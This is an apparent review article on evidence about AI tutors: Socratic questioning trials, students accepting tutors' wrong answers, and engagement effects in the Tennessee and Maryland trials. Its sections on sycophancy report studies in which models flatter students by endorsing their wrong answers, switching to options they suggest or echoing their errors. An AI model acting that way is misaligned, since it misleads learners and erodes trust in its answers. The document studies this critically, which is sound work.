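Participants made 206 errors with the Socratic tutor and reached the correct equation in the chat after 131 of them (64 percent). On harder versions of the practised problems, they scored 0.24 SD above the average of the two explanation groups. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The personalized explanation group's low score also accounts for part of it, since the Socratic group scored about six percentage points above the generic explanation group.

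The tutor gave no advantage on the other two questions. Scores on the missing-side problem rose from 15 percent before practice to 64 percent afterwards, by about the same amount in every group, although none of the practice problems covered it. Some of that rise would have happened without practice, because the researchers had selected people who got the first such problem wrong. Even so, trying problems and seeing the right answers probably taught people a lot without any tutor.

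Personalized explanations did no better than generic ones, and neither reliably beat showing only the correct answer. People read the personalized explanation in addition to the generic one, so it may have repeated what they had just read or given them too much to take in. A tutor that gave the personalized explanation instead of the generic one might do better. For now, the ability to explain each student's own mistake gives a school little reason to pay for a tutor.

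The strongest objection to the Socratic tutor is that it takes longer. The other groups finished three problems in about seven minutes, so they could have done almost three more in the extra six and a half minutes the tutor took. Asher and colleagues predict that the tutor would still work better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they did not test this. Their finding that plain practice works well gives some reason to doubt the prediction.

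Participants found the session less frustrating (by 0.39 SD), less draining and more interesting than the explanation groups found theirs, even though it took longer. Effort and strain fell most for those who had started furthest behind. Where students choose how long to practise, these differences could matter more than a small gain on a test. But the tutor was also instructed to be encouraging, and its praise may explain part of the good mood and may also have made people overconfident. They rated how well the session had prepared them 0.52 SD higher, a much larger difference than in their scores.

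Participants who corrected more of their errors with the tutor also did better on the test, but quicker learners would correct more errors in any case. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, though it covers only one skill in one session, with paid adults whose average age was 40 and who took the test right afterwards.

### School pupils a week later

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a similar design on more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In one mathematics lesson, every pupil used practice software called NUMI, which provided videos, exercises and, after mistakes, worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor, which took them through the solution step by step after their first mistake. After later mistakes, it alternated between these walkthroughs and the plain worked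 solution.

NUMI also had a button for help with the first step, which showed a question with two answers, one of them a plausible misconception. Once pupils had used the button, it disappeared until they had attempted two more questions. Separately, the researchers required half the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, a pupil who clicked through the help without thinking would still face the next question. The rule and the disappearing button are a crude form of fading, though the trial did not test either against constant help.

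Among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row, the AI tutor raised the chance of a correct next attempt after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. With the tutor, they needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer to get there. Some of the gain came from the first-step button, especially early on.

A week later, 40.2 percent of the pupils with AI correctly answered a test question on the first exercise they had practised, against 37.0 percent of those without it (p = 0.065). This gain of about 0.06 SD is far below the 0.24 SD that Asher and colleagues found minutes after practice, although a single question is a noisy measure. There was no difference on a topic the pupils had not practised. Requiring three correct answers in a row raised the share of pupils who got them by 28.7 percentage points, but did not by itself improve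 scores a week later. Making pupils persist was not enough, since they can reach a streak by guessing or repeating a pattern.

The slower pace is a drawback in a lesson of fixed length. Pupils with the AI tutor were 10.4 percentage points less likely to reach the fifth question. A teacher with a short lesson could use the walkthroughs for the most important problems and worked solutions for the rest.

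### Explaining the reasoning to classmates

A student can get through a chat by typing short fragments, but a classmate will ask what the fragments mean. Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya (2026), in *We're economists who designed a chatbot to help our students reason*, combined chatbot use with conversation between classmates in a macroeconomics course at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse in spring 2025. They built Macro Buddy, a version of ChatGPT without web access, from their lecture transcripts, slides and homework questions. If a student asked why lower prices might increase spending, it might reply with a question about what happens to people's purchasing power when prices fall.

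The course had 140 students in four sections. After the first exam, the researchers randomly assigned each section one way of studying: alone, in groups, alone with Macro Buddy, or in groups with Macro Buddy. Exams were in person, without notes or AI. Average scores fell in every section on the second exam. On the third, several weeks after the change, the section with both groups and Macro Buddy scored highest. Students who worked alone with Macro Buddy also outscored those who worked alone without it, while groups without it improved less.

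The two economists suggest that students tested their understanding on the chatbot and then had to explain it to their classmates. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because only one section used each way of studying. A livelier group or a better time of day could have produced the same ranking. Their article also gives no effect sizes. The underlying paper appears to be *The Invisible Hand of Gen-AI*, which Shakya's list, *Education and Teaching Economics*, describes as forthcoming in *The Journal of Economic Education*.

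The registered plan for *The Impact of Customized AI Tutoring on Group Learning*, a trial scheduled for January to May 2026, has a better design. It assigns individual students at random, reshuffles the groups of five each session, and ends the practice with a ten-minute quiz taken without aids. Because all the students work in groups, the trial can measure what an AI tutor adds to group study, but not what classmates add for students using the tutor.

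Until there is stronger evidence, a teacher can easily try combining the tutor with peer explanation. Students could work through a problem with the tutor, close it, and explain the solution to a partner who worked on a different problem. A student who had only followed the tutor's questions would probably get stuck partway through the explanation.

### How questioning goes wrong

A tutor's questions can easily be too hard, so that a student who could not answer one question now faces several, or so narrow that the student fills in a blank and the tutor does the reasoning. The tutor in the fence experiment had the correct equation in its instructions, but it still failed to bring people to the answer after 36 percent of their errors.

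Asher and colleagues expect questioning to help most on problems that a student cannot solve alone but can solve in pieces. On easy problems it would waste time, and students who lack the basics may need ordinary teaching first. A trial in Taiwan, reported by The Hechinger Report, supports the emphasis on difficulty. Close to 800 high-school students learned Python with the same AI tutor, which did not give answers. Some got a fixed sequence of problems, while software kept adjusting the difficulty for the others. The的 students with adjusted problems did better on the final exam. They also practised for about twice as long, which may be how the adjustment helped.

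Teachers can also write smaller questions in advance for the most common mistakes and leave the rest to the language model. Asher and colleagues point out that their experiment does not show the questioning needs a language model. Their model cost about 12 cents per person for three problems, which would add up over a school year.

Frustration is the failure a classroom teacher will notice first. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a British classroom trial in which human tutors checked the messages that LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, drafted for pupils.

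One tutor said that pupils "quite often" got frustrated with the questioning and lost interest in the problem, so the tutor overrode the AI's draft. Another valued the drafts because they asked pupils why they had chosen an answer, where the tutor would have tried to identify the misconception directly. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, pupils who had help from the supervised AI got the first question of the next unit right 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils with a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

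The adults in the fence experiment were less frustrated with questions than with explanations, perhaps because the tutor gave the solution after a handful of questions at most. A tutor without a human supervisor needs a similar limit, and it should switch to explaining sooner if a student repeats the same wrong answer.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that pupils' messages to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, which reveal little of their reasoning. A one-word reply can be right by luck, and with two options, as in NUMI's first-step question, a guess is right half the time. The tutor can ask for a whole equation or a reason instead, and it should always return the student to the full problem, because a student who answers "10" when asked how many feet the gate saves may still write x + 2y = 500.

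More hints do not necessarily mean more thinking. Temple University (2026) summarises a study by Joshua Mask of 32 honours economics students who had an AI tutor in their homework software. Students who used more hints made more attempts per question but did not get higher homework or exam scores. Use of the tutor fell sharply over the semester. The class was small and weaker students may have asked for more hints, so the study cannot show that the hints were useless.

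Finally, students may leave any tutor that withholds answers for an unrestricted chatbot. UC San Diego's *This Bespoke AI Tutor Helps Students Learn* (2025) describes a tutor built as an alternative to such chatbots, which its developers hoped students would find more fulfilling. None of the trials above measured how many students leave. Asher and colleagues did exclude 10 people whose typing patterns suggested that they had used AI to cheat, in a paid session of about 20 minutes with no grade at stake. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Turkish students learned nothing extra from the hints-only tutor because they lost interest once they realized it would not give answers. Those students spent extra time with their tutor, which counts against this explanation, though they were supervised.

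A teacher can check for most of these failures in the tutor's logs. The most useful figure is how often students correct a mistake before the tutor gives the answer. If that share is low, the questions are too hard or the students are waiting for the tutor to give the answer. If it is high but students miss the next similar problem, the questions are probably giving the answer away. If students who struggle in class get their homework right on the first attempt, that suggests they have used another chatbot.

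## Preventing students from accepting wrong answers

An AI tutor can ask good questions and still get the answer wrong. In the fence experiment, ordinary software checked every equation, but such a check is hard to build for an essay or a discussion of history. Error rates depend on the subject and the set-up. In the British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 5 of the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted contained factual errors, about 0.1 percent. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam (7 percent), although the instructors had given the model the correct answers. The feedback was free of errors on only 13 of the 38 exam tasks.

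### Why learners accept them

Learners who know too little to spot a mistake often see no reason to look for one. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners in an experiment led by Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology often checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already believed. Learners with no belief, or a wrong one, saw no clash, so they didn't check. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially on a topic that was new to them. Li said that chatbots "can sound very eloquent and confident" and that people take this for competence.

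Checking also takes effort, and it seldom seems worthwhile. A student has to find the right page of the textbook, understand it and compare it with the tutor's reply. If 7 percent of replies are wrong, about 13 checks in 14 only confirm that the reply was right.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct test of deference to a chatbot. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

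Even so, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who did not. Learners had the chatbot's help during practice, so this gap mainly shows that they carried its mistakes into their answers. The researchers also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task.

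The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers had less control over who saw errors than in a randomized trial, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The 15 percent may also understate how many people noticed errors, because some may have seen one and not reported it. But a gap of 30 points or more in practice scores is hard to explain if most learners ignored the wrong answers without reporting them.

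People who had used chatbots less, those whose first language was not English, and those who trusted the chatbot more reported fewer of its errors. Practice scores fell further for women and for people who knew less about statistics. Li suggests introducing the chatbot only after students' first encounter with a concept, for instance when they revise for a test. In Berlin, a ten-minute wait before using the tutor did not help, but that tutor drew its answers from the course text, and ten minutes of reading gives students little knowledge for checking answers.

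Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, observed how students responded to GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than planted ones. In the study, 212 university students used GPT-4o while studying either Python or game theory, and another 106 studied without it. GPT-4o got nearly all the Python assignment right but often failed on medium and hard game theory problems. When it was wrong on an easy problem, students often ended up with the right answer, but they seldom did on medium and hard problems. Most of the corrections on easy problems matched a later, correct reply from GPT-4o, so even there students rarely caught the mistake by themselves.

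Wrong advice can also lead students to abandon a right answer. Yi and colleagues describe a student who entered the correct answer to a game theory problem, asked GPT-4o, and replaced it with the model's wrong one. They give this as an illustration and do not report how often it happened. Students who corrected the AI's errors did better on the exam afterwards, but this group probably included many who understood the material best. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to question the AI or try a problem first.

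### Wrong feedback that did not reduce learning

A randomized experiment by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, seems to contradict the Stevens result. In four groups, 252 learners worked on the same 12 mathematics problems. One group received accurate AI feedback, one feedback that was wrong half the time, one feedback that was always wrong, and one no feedback. The group whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than the group without feedback, as did the group with accurate feedback.

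Learners whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than learners who got no feedback. The more often the feedback was wrong, the less accurate learners rated it, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed the mistakes and thought harder about them. Teachers already use wrong solutions on purpose. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research in which students who corrected wrong worked examples understood the material more deeply than students who saw only correct ones.

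The two results are compatible if errors help learners who notice them and harm learners who don't. Learners soon notice when a tutor is always wrong, but they come to trust one that is usually right and so accept its occasional errors. Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains for the always-right and always-wrong groups but not for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They also used identical questions before and after practice, so they tested whether people learned to solve those questions, not whether they picked up a misconception that would affect their answers to others.

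The Stevens study is the better guide to ordinary use, because no school would buy a tutor that is always wrong. A teacher can still use Steinbach's result by collecting replies in which the tutor made a real mistake, telling students that each one contains an error, and asking them to find it.

### Shorter answers, expressed doubt and warnings

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to the chatbot's style. The first, shorter replies, helped learners detect more of the errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see in a shorter reply. Learners did not consult the textbook or other resources any more than before. Short replies help students find mistakes they can catch by reading closely, but a false fact stated briefly is still hard to catch.

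The second change made the chatbot always express uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that learners need a more credible signal and something to keep them working when they stop using the chatbot.

A tutor that sounds unsure about everything doesn't help students decide which answers to check. They can only trust it less overall, which protects them from its errors but also makes them less likely to accept its correct explanations. Doubt is more useful when it is specific. A tutor could say that it is confident about the method but that the student should recalculate the last figure, or it could give the textbook page where the student can check the answer. However, models are not always good at identifying their own errors, and a tutor that expresses doubt in the wrong places could make matters worse.

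Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested such a warning with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo, who practised systems of linear equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. One group saw a pop-up message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group's message only asked them to read his hints carefully. The software was otherwise identical, and Maddox never made a mistake because the researchers had written all the hints in advance.

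The pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per problem-solving step, compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). Their error rates and time per step did not differ significantly. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so Nagashima and colleagues could not report learning results.

The experiment shows that a single sentence can change what pupils do. It does not show that they judged the hints better, since there were no wrong hints to reject. It is also odd to respond to a warning that a source may be unreliable by asking it for more help. Some pupils may have wanted a second hint to check the first, while others may have felt less sure of themselves and relied on Maddox more. A school that adds a warning should measure whether students reject more wrong answers, rather than take extra activity as a sign that the warning works.

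### Tutors that agree with the student's mistake

A sycophantic tutor instead defers to the student. *EduWild* (2026), which classifies the failures of chatbots set up by teachers, gives the example of a bot that confirms a student's wrong derivative.

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how easily a student's remark can mislead a model. The study gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard AI benchmark, first on their own and then with a remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the options. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the remark named a wrong option and rose by about as much when it named the right one. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, gave the correct option B a probability of 64 percent, but when the imagined student asked whether the answer was C, it gave C a probability of 99 percent.

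A "yes" from such a tutor is therefore less reliable than it seems. Weaker students are harmed most because they suggest more wrong answers. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned on 6 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent for the older GPT-4o. However, Arvin used simulated students and required the models to reply with a single letter. A model that works through the problem before replying may switch less often.

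Having students try a problem before the tutor helps, which the evidence otherwise favours, gives a sycophantic model mistakes to agree with. In the pilot for *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one behaved much alike when participants asked only what was wrong with a program, because the question revealed no belief for the chatbot to agree with. The researchers therefore had participants write down their own guesses first in the main experiment.

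In one experiment, 24 undergraduates each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had instructed one to validate the user's beliefs. With that chatbot, the students achieved 4.8 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 49.3 percent with the other. They brought misconceptions to both equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, but the sycophantic one led them further in the wrong direction. One student who followed its irrelevant code through several failed attempts said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

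Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. The ordinary chatbot's honest corrections didn't always work either. One student insisted that a model was not overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work on new data), ignored the chatbot's correct advice, and later called the chatbot unreliable. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately made one chatbot more agreeable, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about commercial tutors.

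A third experiment used an ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o, with no such instructions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults with little chatbot experience rank items by their usefulness in imagined survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. The rankings were judged against expert rankings that GPT-4o did not have. On average, 2.2 items in a person's first ranking were not in the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item in that ranking was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse its advice and the person's final ranking were.

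Part of this link may arise because laypeople and GPT-4o independently misjudge the same items as useful. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a model tends to reuse what is already in the conversation, with no intention to please. Either way, the student gets the mistake back as if it were a second opinion.

Between the tasks, all the participants watched a video about sycophancy, and half were also trained to counter it by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism, and requesting evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was much less likely to give the trained participants' wrong items the same rank they had (odds ratio 0.26). But it repeated just as many of the wrong items, and the participants' final rankings did not improve. A lesson on prompting is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

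Giving the tutor the correct solution is a better defence, though the statistics exam shows that some errors will remain. Before Bo's ordinary chatbot replied, a separate step compared the student's message with the solutions and listed the student's misconceptions. The researchers found that this made GPT-4.1 more likely to correct them, even without an instruction to do so. But the sycophantic chatbot received the same list, so this step doesn't protect students if the tutor's prompt tells it to please them. The likely mistakes that teachers in Turkey wrote into the GPT Tutor prompt served a similar purpose to Bo's list.

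Student ratings are a poor way to find out whether a tutor is sycophantic, because people like agreement. Stanford University (2026) reports that AI models endorsed users' positions 49 percent more often than people did on questions about personal advice. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) reports that people in the same research judged agreeable chatbots more trustworthy and helpful, and became more convinced that they were right. The live comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers told the less agreeable chatbot to treat users' actions as unjustified (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). The questions also concerned personal conflicts, not schoolwork, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises the same objection to judging AI by users' approval in everyday tasks.

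A tutor that remembers its students may be more likely to accept their wrong answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tend to agree more when they have any background about the user. A developer who adds a memory of past sessions should test the tutor again with wrong answers, even if the version without memory corrected them.

### Conformity to an AI that gives reasons

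People also adopt an AI's view on questions that no fact can settle. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people go along with a majority that is plainly wrong. They gave 165 adults in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of these, some participants first heard most of a group of six actors on a video call give the same unpopular answer. Others heard that answer from a recorded synthetic voice they believed was an AI, either with a sentence or two of justification or with none.

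The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and significantly more than the AI that gave none. In the human group, 56 percent of the answers participants gave aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form, compared with 2.6 percent in the group whose AI gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people outwardly complied with the human majority, while the AI's arguments changed their minds.

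The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Spoken and written answers also matched almost perfectly in the group whose AI gave no reasons and had little influence, so the match may only mean that people feel no need to perform for a machine. The paper's description of its conformity measure is also confusing. It counts closeness to answers derived from the control group as conformity, yet the researchers wrote the scripted answers to contradict that group.

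If the result holds, it matters for AI tutors because they are meant to explain. Students may find a wrong answer harder to reject when it comes with a plausible reason, so asking the tutor to justify its answer is not enough of a check. Students need a source that does not depend on the tutor, such as a worked example, a calculation or a classmate who has solved the problem alone. Classmates are not always independent, though, because an AI teammate's persona can sway a whole group.

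### Measuring deference

Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. Lena accepts all 100. Omar rejects 6 of the wrong answers but also 9 of the right ones. Each student gets a point for every right answer they accept and every wrong answer they reject.

| | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Total correct decisions | 90% | 87% |
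| Wrong answers accepted | 100% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 0% | 10% |

Lena has the higher total, although she may not have read any of the answers. Her 90 percent is the tutor's accuracy and doesn't measure her own judgement. Total accuracy hides deference because the tutor's right answers outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so a small drop in the share of right answers a student accepts can outweigh a large rise in the share of wrong answers the student corrects.

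A teacher needs the figures in both of the last two rows. Omar accepts 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and the difference of 50 percentage points measures how well he tells them apart. Lena's difference is zero. A student who rejected 15 answers at random would also have a difference of about zero, because they would accept about 85 percent of each kind. That student would be more suspicious than Lena but no better at judging answers. A warning or an expression of doubt works only if it widens the difference, and not if it merely makes students distrustful, so that they reject more right and wrong answers alike.

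Recording a student's own answer before the tutor replies shows whether the tutor corrected a wrong answer or led the student away from a right one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts these as "good switches" and "bad switches" among people who answered questions together with AI systems. The teams got 81.7 percent right, while the people alone got a little over a third, so most switches were good. But some people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which the team score alone would not have shown. Only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both of the AI responses people were offered.

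These counts still don't show whether a student checked. Omar may have worked carefully through the four wrong answers he accepted and failed to find the mistake, in which case he needs more teaching in the subject, not a lecture on trust. Lena may have checked a few right answers too. A teacher can ask students to note how they checked each answer, or look in the logs for follow-up questions and opened sources.

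Ten wrong answers are also too few to judge one student. Omar's 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent, so it is better to pool results across a class. Planting a few errors in a practice session is quicker than checking every answer from ordinary use to find the wrong ones. Students should know beforehand that the session contains mistakes, and the teacher should correct every one before the students leave, because undetected errors did harm in the Stevens study. Students who expect errors will check more than usual, so the session measures how well they can detect mistakes more than how often they defer to the AI at home.

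Sycophancy needs a separate test. The teacher can give the tutor common wrong answers, worded as a confident student would word them, and count how often it agrees.

### What changes as tutors make fewer errors

If the tutor's accuracy rises to 99 percent and both students keep their habits, Lena's total rises to 99 percent and Omar's to about 90. The more accurate the tutor, the more a total score rewards accepting everything. The tutor would have to be wrong more than about one time in seven for a student with Omar's skill at spotting errors to score higher by rejecting answers that look wrong than by accepting them all. Current tutors are often wrong much less than that, so a student who defers may be making a sensible choice for the next homework mark.

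As models improve, their remaining errors will be harder for students to catch. Yi and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and February 2026 on their assignment questions, and the newer ones did much better at medium and hard game theory. Their remaining errors are mostly on the difficult problems, where students seldom corrected GPT-4o. Students also get less practice at detecting mistakes. At LearnLM's error rate, a student who reads 100 messages has about a 13 percent chance of seeing any factual errors, so planted errors become more useful for training as well as for measurement.

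Noticing a tutor's mistake does not necessarily make students more careful. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students who noticed a mistake thought less of the tutor but usually explained the mistake away, whether they believed the tutor was human or AI. One student, whose AI tutor had accepted a wrong description of some code, called the mistake "expected" and guessed that the AI had forgotten the answer.

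The comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o suggests that greater accuracy alone will not remove sycophancy. Deferring to the tutor would also still harm learning, because Lena would skip the reasoning even if the tutor never made a mistake. Teachers could therefore give homework credit for checking the tutor's answer, for example by solving the problem with a second method or testing the answer on a case the student made up.

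## Keeping students engaged with the tutor and the course

Hints, guiding questions and warnings about errors help only students who use the tutor. Students can disengage in two ways when a school introduces an AI tutor. They may ignore the tutor, so it changes little for them. Or they may do less of everything else, such as reading, quizzes and discussions, and learn less than they would have without it. A trial in Tennessee schools found that pupils ignored a tutor, and a trial at the University of Maryland found that students did less in their courses.

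### Pupils who rarely used the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of videos and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

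The grades with Khan Academy gained about 0.06 SD a year more in mathematics than the grades without it. The difference was about 0.08 SD in the second year and too small to distinguish from zero in the first.

Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo messages with records of about 100,000 exercise sessions for 563 pupils in the second year, with each session covering one pupil's work on one exercise. Although 96 percent of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

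About 39 percent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13 percent were low-effort replies such as "idk". Another 9 percent were unrelated to mathematics, such as requests for jokes. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, because even a cooperative pupil will send short replies to short questions.

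The researchers give examples, altered slightly to protect the pupils' privacy. One pupil explained that an angle had to be 60 degrees because it was smaller than a right angle and all the other options were larger. When Khanmigo asked another pupil about the rows and columns of a rectangle, the pupil told it to just give the answer. The pupil had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. A pupil who gets no credit for correcting a mistake has little reason to talk to a tutor about it.

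Making the tutor more visible did not lead pupils to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. Pupils were no more likely to write to it, and those who did wrote no more messages. During that school year, weekly practice among pupils still in the remedial programme rose from 42 to 48 minutes, but conversations with the tutor stayed at about 2.6 a week. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way."

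### How much the tutor contributed in Tennessee

The gains probably came mainly from practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice in an average classroom, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. Pupils in the Tennessee trial practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year. At these rates, that much practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without AI. The actual gain was 0.084 SD, near the top of this range, so Khanmigo may have made a small contribution, but supervised sessions could also explain the result.

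Oreopoulos and Low also compared pupils within the grades that had Khanmigo. Each extra skill mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 SD higher. An extra weekly conversation was associated with a score 0.006 SD higher, but pupils who chatted more were also practising more productively, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. Oreopoulos and Low calculated this figure by scaling up the second-year gain, because pupils leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve and so spent only about 60 percent of the year in them. The calculation assumes that pupils stopped benefiting when they left, so 0.14 SD is too high if they went on benefiting. The figure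 also combines the effects of practice and the tutor, so it does not show how much the AI added.

The licence cost about 15 dollars per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars, so the programme may still be good value for a school that already staffs such sessions. But on this evidence, a school with good practice software has little reason to expect further gains from adding a chatbot.

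### Students who did less of the course

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The university had built a chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials each instructor selected, such as slides and lecture transcripts. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the assistant to their course websites. Students were free to use it or not.

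In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They viewed fewer pages on the course website (by 0.37 SD) and were active there on fewer days (by 0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes quizzes, assignment submissions and discussion replies, was 0.90 SD lower. If participation follows a bell curve, the average student with access was at about the 18th percentile of students without it. Homework scores were no better, or worse.

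The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college. If this difference is real, it matters because these students often have fewer people to ask about how college works. But Liu and colleagues found few other differences between groups, and one large difference can arise by chance when researchers compare many groups.

Students who did use the assistant mostly asked it for information, explanations or solutions, which made up 73.8 percent of requests. Another 11.3 percent were for help with practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Students with weaker high-school grades tended to use it more than those with stronger grades.

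### The dispute over the Maryland trial

The reported drops in performance and engagement are hard to explain by students using the assistant instead of the course, because too few of them used it. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Most use was in one or two science and technology courses, around exam dates. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that a tool so few people used should have had almost no effect, and that a reader could reasonably dismiss the results for that reason alone.

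The arithmetic supports his doubt about the mechanism. If the assistant had affected only the 15 percent who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average to lower the overall average by 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student below the first percentile. The drop in participation would require a 6 SD loss among users. Use may have been higher in the same-course sections than overall, but it would have to be several times higher for these losses to be plausible.

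This also limits how much substitution can explain the results. Substitution means that students get from the tutor what they used to get from the course. Liu and colleagues expected some harmless substitution, since a student who asks the assistant when an assignment is due doesn't need to open the course page. But students who never used the assistant could not have replaced anything with it, and asking a chatbot about a deadline doesn't replace taking a quiz or posting in a discussion. The fall in participation looks more like withdrawal, in which students do less and nothing takes its place.

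The researchers point to the wider AI environment, an explanation that does not depend on students using the assistant. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that students also had access to other AI tools. L O L G O P (2026), a commentator who opposes the rush to put AI in schools, describes the suggested mechanism in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*: an official assistant made AI seem expected or permitted, which changed how students worked even if they never opened it. The University of Maryland's summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, confirms that the findings held for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it.

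This explanation is possible, but if students had handed more of their work to ChatGPT, their homework scores should have risen, as they did in the Chinese data. Scores in Maryland didn't rise. If those students also submitted fewer assignments, though, their overall scores could have fallen, which would hide such a rise.

Differences between instructors are another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues randomized the 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students, and one strict grader lowers the marks of a whole section. Randomization evens out such differences over many instructors, but 15 in each group is few. Instructors with the assistant may also have set fewer quizzes or discussions, perhaps because they expected it to do some of the work, and recorded participation would then fall even if students were just as willing to take part.

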